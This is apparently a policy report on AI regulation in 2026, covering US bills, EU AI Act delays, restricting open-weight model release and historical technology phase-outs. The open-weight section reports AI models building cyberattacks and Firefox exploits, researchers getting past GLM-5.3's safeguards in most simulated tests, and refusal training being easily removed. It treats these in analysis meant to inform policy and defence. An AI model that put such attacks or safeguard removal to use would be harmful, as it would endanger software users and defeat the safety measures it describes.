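Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor. Senators from both parties were also preparing a safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

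The main proposals of 2026 differ in how much power they give the federal government and what happens to state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first proposal in the table below, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the second. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the last three.

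| Proposal | Main federal rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June | A national framework for AI | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size | Uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | The government can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |
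| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding safety standards | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act, December | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for harm their models do to others | Stronger ones remain |

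Anthropic's draft AI safety bill is the clearest case of a company trying to write its own rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop and prevent stronger regulation later. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

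A month later, Amodei proposed a stronger law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. He now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance alone to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would let federal law override state rules on more ordinary matters, such as labelling AI content.

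The Accord had not removed the pressure for a law by December, if that was its purpose. The bills introduced after it are stronger than earlier ones. But the summer's AI incidents and the Democrats' victory could explain the difference, and Congress might have acted sooner without the Accord. The public was already worried in September, when 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

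### What the change to binding law costs

The biggest drawback of moving to binding law may be the time it takes. Almost two years passed between when California's SB 1047 was introduced and when SB 53 took effect, even though the state could build on the companies' existing frameworks. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

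At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates for training costs, 3.5-fold a year, a frontier training run would by then cost

$$3.5^{1.5} \approx 6.5$$

times as much as when the law passed. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears within six to twelve months could also happen before most of the law took effect. A shorter delay would leave the regulator less time to hire staff and write standards, so legislators might do better to start simple duties such as incident reporting immediately and leave the rest for later.

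The government also needs people who can judge the evidence. Its centre for testing AI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. Outside evaluators are also scarce. The evaluation group METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and the same arrangement at all six signatories of the Accord would take 36 people.

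The work of replacing earlier arrangements is a transfer cost, though most of these salaries are not. If six companies hire auditors who use six different methods, and a law then requires a seventh, the companies have to replace contracts, records and software. If the law instead adopts one of the existing methods, the earlier commitments save money, and the company already using that method has almost no transfer cost.

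Conflict between state and federal law also makes the move to binding law harder. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House's policy framework would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A coalition that includes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) instead asked the Senate to set binding standards and let states add to them.

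A single national rule would save companies from following many different state rules, but this benefit is still small for frontier developers because California's and New York's laws are so similar. Overriding the state laws would also waste some of the work that companies and state officials have already done. A federal minimum would preserve that work, but more states might add their own rules.

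### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union has moved in the other direction by postponing parts of a binding law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Some of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and others from 2 August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the first group to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

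A practical reason for the delay was that officials had not finished the technical standards companies needed. While the amendment loosened some rules, it also banned apps that make fake nude images.

Companies that had prepared on time lost some money. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a supplier with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to run it. A supplier that was ready in August 2026 had its system 16 months earlier than necessary, so it paid about €95,000 in extra running costs, plus €13,000 to €22,000 in interest if it borrowed the set-up cost at 5%. The set-up cost is not lost if the supplier still needs the system in 2027, but part of it would be if the final standards required something different.

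Preparing early also has benefits. A supplier can find faults in its product sooner, and careful customers such as hospitals may prefer a product that already meets the rules. These benefits may exceed €100,000 for a large supplier but probably not for a small one with few customers. Nobody has good figures on how many companies gained or lost overall.

The delay may also change how companies treat the next deadline. Suppose it costs 10 units to prepare on time, 14 to rush if a company has waited and the deadline holds, and 9 to prepare later if the government postpones it. If $q$ is the chance of postponement, waiting is cheaper when

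$$9q + 14(1 - q) < 10$$

which means that $q$ has to be above 80%. One postponement may not make companies that confident, but a second one might. If most companies then wait, the government has a stronger reason to postpone again, because so few are ready.

### Capture, premature rules and self-policing

Critics of regulation argue that large companies use it to keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's November proposal "regulatory capture". Compliance does cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. An audit team that costs $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue but 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Legislators can reduce this problem with thresholds. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, where the same team would cost at most 4% of revenue. Capture is harder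 to prevent when companies help decide what the rules require, as the leaked draft shows. Voluntary rules carry the same danger, since companies may write them without any legislator involved.

Early rules can also become outdated. SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of that after two years, and the law would no longer cover it. California requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them. Europe's experience suggests that laws are less permanent than this implies. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the postponement took about eight months. That speed may reassure a government that wants to loosen a rule, but it is a risk for one that relies on the rule for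 protection.

The usual argument for self-policing is that companies understand their models better than officials do and can change their methods faster. This is a good reason to let companies design the tests, but not to let them choose who checks the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

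Under the Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. A law could keep the same auditors and testing methods but have a regulator assign and pay the auditors, at the companies' expense. Switching would be easy, since the main change would be to the auditors' contracts.

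## Moving from open to restricted release of models

A developer can publish a private model's weights at any time, but once it has published them, it can change its approach only for its next model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse, improve the safeguards, choose who uses the model and withdraw it.

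### Models already released and models still to come

A restriction therefore affects only new models, and those already released are widespread. Meta reported in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. A month later, the Chinese company Alibaba counted over 100,000 models that other developers had derived from its Qwen family. Download counts exaggerate the number of copies, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but anyone with a single copy can make more.

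Further training can also make old weights more capable. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, made its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by training the earlier Kimi K3 much more. K3's weights were already public, so anyone with enough chips and skill could have attempted something similar.

The effect of restricting new releases depends on who adopts the restriction. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The table assumes that developers who keep publishing stay as far behind as they are now, and that no third country overtakes them.

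| Who stops publishing weights | Lag of the best open-weight model now | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 3 months |
| American developers | 3 months | 3 months |
| Chinese developers | 3 months | 6 months |
| All developers | 3 months | 15 months |

If the United States alone restricted new releases, attackers could still download a model as capable as those available before the restriction. Even if every country restricted new releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already public, would remain in circulation.

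### How long one restriction lasts

If a developer withholds a model with a dangerous ability and another developer publishes an equally capable model five months later, the first developer has kept the ability out of public hands for five months, no matter how long it keeps its own weights private.

The length of this head start depends on the ability measured and the type of test. Across many tasks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, found a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking. AISI's July estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers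 can't prepare for as easily.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing AI than the figures show.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders' head start lasted about five months, because by the end of August the Chinese developer Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers consider similarly capable of building attacks.

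Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models were catching up too fast for the restriction to matter. This undervalues what defenders can do during a five-month lag, since a software company can correct a fault in weeks. But defenders also have to repair the vulnerabilities they find, and some repairs take far longer than five months, as when a hospital needs to replace an old computer system, which may take years.

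### Distillation, theft and independent work

A capability can also spread without anyone publishing the original weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, without needing the stronger model's weights. The technique is common and legal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". How much of China's progress is due to distillation is disputed. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains Z.ai's results more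 simply, saying the company is very good at its work. Z.ai was founded in 2019, and researchers at Tsinghua University released the first model in its GLM series in 2021.

Each camp has a reason to favor its own answer. American developers want the government's help against competitors, and Chinese developers want credit for their own research. Z.ai caught up with Mythos, a model the public couldn't use, which is evidence against the official's view. The evidence is weak, though, because Z.ai could have learned from other strong American models on sale by then.

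Better evidence on how much Chinese developers depend on distillation may come in 2027. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new technical barriers to distillation in October. If distillation explains most of China's progress and the barriers work, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones. If the lag stays the same, either the barriers failed or Chinese developers relied less on the outputs of American models than US officials think.

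Thieves are another channel. Meta gave only approved researchers access to the first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights online. Suppose there is a chance $h$ each month that someone steals a withheld model and publishes it, and that another developer publishes an equivalent after $L$ months. The restriction then lasts on average

$$\frac{1-(1-h)^L}{h}$$

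months. With $h$ at 5% and $L$ at five months, this is 4.5 months, so perfect security would add only half a month. If nobody published an equivalent for two years, the average would be about 14 months and perfect security would add ten. Guarding the weights therefore pays off most when other developers also stop publishing. The formula leaves out thieves who keep the model to themselves, such as a foreign intelligence service, and good security is valuable against them in any case.

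Others can quickly replicate a withheld model, even with far less money than its developer. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two graduate students trained their own version with about $50,000 of computing and published it that August, before OpenAI released the original. Few students could afford to replicate a frontier model today, but several companies could.

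### Developers that changed course

Meta has changed direction more often than any other large developer. After years of publishing Llama's weights, it withheld those of its next model, Muse Spark (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, April 2026). In August it published a small model that runs on a laptop and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). A month later it wouldn't tell Constantin whether it would also release the weights of version 1.3 (*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

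In one week in October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, at the time the strongest American open-weight model, and Muse Wonder, a more capable model that customers can't download (李, 2026, *Meta 全新 Muse Wonder 模型向 OpenAI 发起挑战，但使用权限附带诸多限制*).

Meta has given no figure for what these changes cost. It most likely lost standing among developers who build on open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's move to closed release doesn't explain all of this, because Llama's reception was already middling. But developers who had switched to Chinese models in the meantime had little reason to switch back, since those models were still better in October.

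OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025, when it published the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. This change was easy because OpenAI kept its best models private and had no open-weight business to replace.

A developer that moves from open to closed release also has to compete with its own earlier models. If the last open version is good enough for most customers, they have no reason to pay for access to the next one.

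### Washington's changing policy

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models and prepare to act on them, but not to restrict publication yet. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights.

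The 2024 advice resembles a Dutch pathway in that it set one policy for the present and held another in reserve, but the reserve policy would now be much less effective. When the agency published its report, the leading open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1, which Raschka puts 71 days behind the closed models of its time. US law could have restricted Meta's later models. By 2026 the leading open-weight developers were Chinese, and a US ban on publication wouldn't have applied to them. A ban in 2024 might not have helped either, because Chinese developers could simply have taken the lead sooner.

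US officials have since turned to discouraging the use of Chinese models. In July 2026 they were considering security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights, a problem officials had already faced with encryption software. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not added Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in response to the distillation allegations.

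*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November officials were discussing a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

Some control remains possible after a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Companies that run open-weight models for others are one possible chokepoint, because they are much easier to find than people who run a model privately. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that one such company processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. But controls on these companies wouldn't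 stop a criminal who has enough chips to run a model without them.

### What restriction costs

Researchers lose access to a model's internals when developers stop publishing weights. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on making models transparent, involves examining or changing those internals. A developer can give selected researchers access to a closed model, but the developer then decides who can scrutinize it.

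When developers stop releasing open models, customers become more dependent on a few suppliers. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep its data private, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Price also matters. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, describes American companies turning to Chinese models, and such price differences help explain why. If American developers stopped publishing weights, many of their users would probably switch to Chinese open-weight models instead of paying for American closed ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes the related argument in an essay that American restrictions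 benefit foreign developers (covered by Nolan, 2026, in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is consistent with the Chinese lead in Raschka's figures.

Z.ai adds that small security teams and volunteer programmers need strong defensive tools too. When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, it decided which defenders got help first.

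### How much harm open-weight models have done

Open-weight models can do serious damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Attackers also use such models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open-weight models or access to other models that had been resold illegally.

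The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which is consistent with the view that open-weight models contributed. The resold access shows that closed release doesn't keep criminals out either, though a developer can cut off an account once it notices the misuse. The agency also found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

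Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, had made a similar prediction in early autumn, arguing that publishing Mythos in April would have caused more incidents but no step change in harm. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but he admitted to being nervous and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He points out that an attacker who has found a vulnerability still has to complete several other steps.

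The evidence up to December supports Lambert on hacking. It also favours spending on defence over restricting release, because better defences work against models already in circulation, while restrictions don't affect them. This reasoning applies less well to biology, because software companies can send a correction to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best. A model that really helped someone with a biological weapon would therefore be much more dangerous to publish, even if it did so only once.

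### Staged and delayed release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and publishes the weights later. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 lasted nine months. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 lasted two weeks, during which selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen quote a view that this showed Chinese risk management becoming more sophisticated. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers in late October and published the weights on 4 November.

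Defenders can't repair much in two weeks, which is short compared with a lag of several months. The early stages are useful mainly as a test, and only if a bad result can stop the last stage. On the day it launched the hosted model, Moonshot promised on its Kimi blog to publish the weights by 4 November, which would have made it awkward to cancel. A developer could instead say in advance which test results would lead it to cancel publication.

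A developer can usefully delay releasing a model until an equally dangerous one is public. Suppose publishing the model would cause 3 units of harm a month, and withholding it deprives users of 1 unit of benefit a month. If an equally dangerous model appears after five months, withholding until then yields a net gain of 15 − 5 = 10 units. After that, publishing the developer's model would add little harm, but withholding it would still deprive users of 1 unit a month. Withholding it for two years would therefore yield a net result of 15 − 24 = −9 units.

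Developers could therefore agree to publish weights only when an equally capable model is already available to download. Amazon's Ergo would have met this condition by Raschka's measure, because it scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for four weeks. A cautious developer would give up little by following this rule. But the rule wouldn't restrain the developer that publishes first, and a later model can be more capable in a specific area even if its general score is no higher.

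### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer might avoid the choice between open and closed release if it could publish a model that was safe no matter who used it. Most existing safeguards don't achieve this. Filters and monitoring work only on computers that the developer controls. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but AISI finds that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

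Some open-weight models rarely refuse to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for a competitor, but SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is consistent with their finding.

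According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. That ability remained high, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the published model did about as well as a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

Filtering the training data looks more durable, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology before training. The models did not fully learn the missing material even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such texts, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and they were small by current standards.

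Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for dangerous biology. Dangerous biology is a narrow subject that most users never need, but a model that can find and fix software bugs has already learned much of what an attacker needs. A developer that wants to sell a good programming model can't filter out that knowledge.

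## What it cost to phase out technologies in wide use

Governments have sometimes phased out technologies that companies had invested heavily in and millions of people relied on. Germany closed its nuclear power plants, the United States removed lead from petrol, and almost every country stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Officials estimated that the benefits of removing lead from petrol were about thirteen times the cost in the first full year. The costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out were probably much greater than the benefits.

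### German nuclear power

Germany's 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity before 2011. The government had agreed with the utilities in 2001 to close them eventually, and a 2002 law fixed how much more electricity each could generate. The law set no closing dates, and owners could transfer unused allowances to newer reactors. In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average.

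Three months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the government reversed itself. It closed eight reactors almost immediately and gave the other nine fixed closing dates up to the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of energy shortages during the war in Ukraine, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each power plant would produce with and without the phase-out. The phase-out cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and most of the rest came from imports and gas.

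| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year, in billions of 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs, including imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The largest cost is about 1,100 extra deaths a year, valued at $7.9 million each. Valuing each death at $3 million lowers the total to $6.4 billion. When Jarvis and colleagues estimated pollution using data from monitoring stations instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion. They also tested whether the phase-out had sped up investment in wind and solar power, which would lower the total to $10.4 billion. The version they published in a journal in 2022, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*,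 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

A large enough accident risk could justify even these costs. The working paper compares the phase-out's cost of $12 billion a year over 21 years, or about $250 billion, with an upper estimate of $750 billion for the cost of Fukushima. On those figures, the phase-out would break even if Germany had a one-in-three chance of such an accident in that period. But Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of one every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. That implies a German risk of about 1% at most over the 21 years. Even if the phase-out cost €3 billion a year, the break-even risk would be about 9%.

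Most of the $12.2 billion comes from pollution by the coal plants that replaced the reactors, and it recurs every year until something cleaner replaces the coal. This part is not a transfer cost, because a country that had always burned coal would suffer the same pollution.

### The cost of changing course twice

Germany created a clearer transfer cost by reversing its nuclear policy twice within four months. The utility E.ON said that after the 2010 decision it had invested several hundred million euros to keep its reactors running longer, and that the 2011 decision made this investment worthless. If the government had kept to the 2002 law, E.ON would have had no reason to spend the money.

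The utilities sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) sets out which losses the state had to address. The state owed nothing for cancelling the 12-year extension, which lawmakers had granted without the companies doing anything to earn it. It did have to provide a remedy for two companies that could no longer use up their 2002 allowances. It also had to provide one for investments made in the 14 weeks between parliament's vote for the extension and the government's moratorium, because the companies could not have expected such a quick reversal.

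Parliament passed new rules in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) found that Parliament still had to do more. In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. The Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The companies dropped their lawsuits in return.

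The whole settlement was smaller than the low end of the published range for one year of the phase-out's social cost. The settlement moved money from taxpayers to shareholders, so adding it to the utilities' losses would count the same loss twice. The ten years of lawsuits added costs for everyone.

Reversing the policy again would be harder. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he regretted the phase-out but could not roll it back. He would need votes in parliament from a far-right party that he refuses to work with. *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that three months later a group of former plant managers told him a restart was technically feasible. They relied on a report by two organisations, at least one of them pro-nuclear, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could run again without subsidies. Even that report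 recommends deciding quickly, because dismantling damages the plants further.

### Leaded petrol in the United States

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which keeps fuel from igniting too early in the engine. The first push to remove lead came because it destroys catalytic converters, which new cars had from 1975 on to clean their exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, and demand for leaded petrol fell as people replaced their cars.

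EPA also limited how much lead refineries could use, with looser limits for small refineries. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, report that the Reagan administration considered relaxing these limits in the early 1980s. Lead levels had already fallen by about 80%, and manufacturers of lead additives argued that the rules were unnecessary. But new evidence linked lead to brain damage in children, and in 1982 EPA tightened the rules instead. It then cut the limit from 1.1 grams per leaded gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. A full ban on lead in petrol for cars followed in 1996.

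Many refiners changed sides during this dispute. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that companies which had opposed lead rules since the 1920s came to oppose repealing them. Several large refiners had already bought the equipment to make petrol with less lead, so they wanted small competitors to face the same limits.

Tradable credits made the lead limits cheaper to meet. Suppose removing a kilogram of lead costs one refinery $20 and another $50. If each removes a kilogram, they spend $70 in total. If the first removes two kilograms and sells the other refinery a credit for $35, they spend $40 and each is $15 better off. From 1985, refiners could also save credits for later, which EPA called banking. A refinery that cut its lead use early could then use more in 1986 or 1987, while it installed new equipment.

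EPA economists expected banking to save about $200 million over three years, roughly a sixth of the rule's cost. Their analysis, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues' *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), gives the following forecast for 1986.

| Effect of the 0.1-gram limit | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Higher refining costs | −608 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
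| Children's medical care and extra schooling avoided | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Lower blood pressure in men, mainly fewer deaths | 5,897 |

The evidence on blood pressure was new, and EPA did not rely on it; without it, the net benefit was still about $1.3 billion. Drivers would save more on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes than refiners would spend, so the rule would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless to people. These figures are forecasts, but Newell and Rogers also judge the programme highly cost-effective in retrospect. They estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though this flexibility probably led to more violations and gave EPA more checking to do.

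Some older engines and farm machines needed lead in their gasoline to protect their valves. EPA concluded that 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon was enough, according to *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A limit of 0.1 grams therefore removed most of the lead without forcing farmers to replace their tractors. By the time of the 1996 ban, many of those engines had worn out.

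### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to stop almost entirely by 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010.

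Critics expected the phase-out to be very expensive. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. Much of the concern was about existing equipment, because a car's air conditioner could outlast the supply of its coolant. Having to replace such equipment early is a transfer cost in the strict sense, but it is hard to measure afterwards because people also replace cars and refrigerators for other reasons.

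By contrast, EPA cut its estimate of the cost per kilogram by about a third between 1988 and the early 1990s, even though the goal had changed from halving CFC use to ending it. CFC users had found cheaper alternatives than forecasters assumed. Makers of spray cans switched to other propellants, and some electronics companies found that they didn't need to clean their circuit boards.

Refrigeration needed new chemicals, which CFC producers could supply. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It expected to sell the replacements, and CFCs brought in only a small share of its revenue. Utilities could not offset the loss of a reactor in the same way, although E.ON and its competitors did earn more from their coal plants.

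The total cost was still large. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated it at about $235 billion worldwide up to 2060, compared with about $459 billion in benefits to fishing, farming and materials. The benefits figure excludes health, which was the main reason for the treaty. EPA has since estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* was right that the costs were substantial, but its claim that the threat had been exaggerated looks weak given these figures.

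Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and did not want to pay to fix it. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover poorer countries' extra costs of complying. It has since received more than $4 billion. China and India joined the treaty soon after the agreement. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories.

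Some CFC production later resumed illegally. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Manufacturers of insulating foam had gone back to using the chemical because it was cheap. Emissions fell again after the discovery, but the cheating had lasted for years under one of the world's most closely monitored treaties.

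### Why the costs differed

| | German nuclear power | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main substitute | Coal power | Other additives and better refining equipment | New chemicals and processes |
| Notice | Days for eight reactors, up to 11 years for the others | 22 years in total, but ten months for the steepest cut | About eight years in rich countries, 22 in poorer ones |
| Producers | Four utilities | About 300 refineries | A few dozen companies |
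| Compensation | €2.4 billion after ten years | None, though refiners could sell credits | A fund for poorer countries |
| Hidden violations | Practically impossible | Difficult for refineries, easy for drivers | Possible for years |

The substitute explains more of the difference than anything else. Germany found one easily because its coal plants were already there, and operating costs rose by only $1.6 billion a year. But coal was much more harmful than the nuclear power it replaced. The substitutes for lead and CFCs also caused problems, though smaller ones. MTBE, one of the additives that replaced lead, leaked into groundwater, and many states banned it. The coolants that replaced CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. Each substitute worked, but a cost estimate based only on its price would have missed the damage.

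Advance notice mainly protects investment. American refiners managed the steepest cut in ten months because many had already installed the equipment in the previous decade. Notice helps only if companies believe it, though. German utilities had known since 2002 that their reactors would close, but the 2010 extension persuaded them to invest again. Advance notice would also not have prevented most of Germany's pollution costs, because fossil plants were still producing more electricity six years after the decision.

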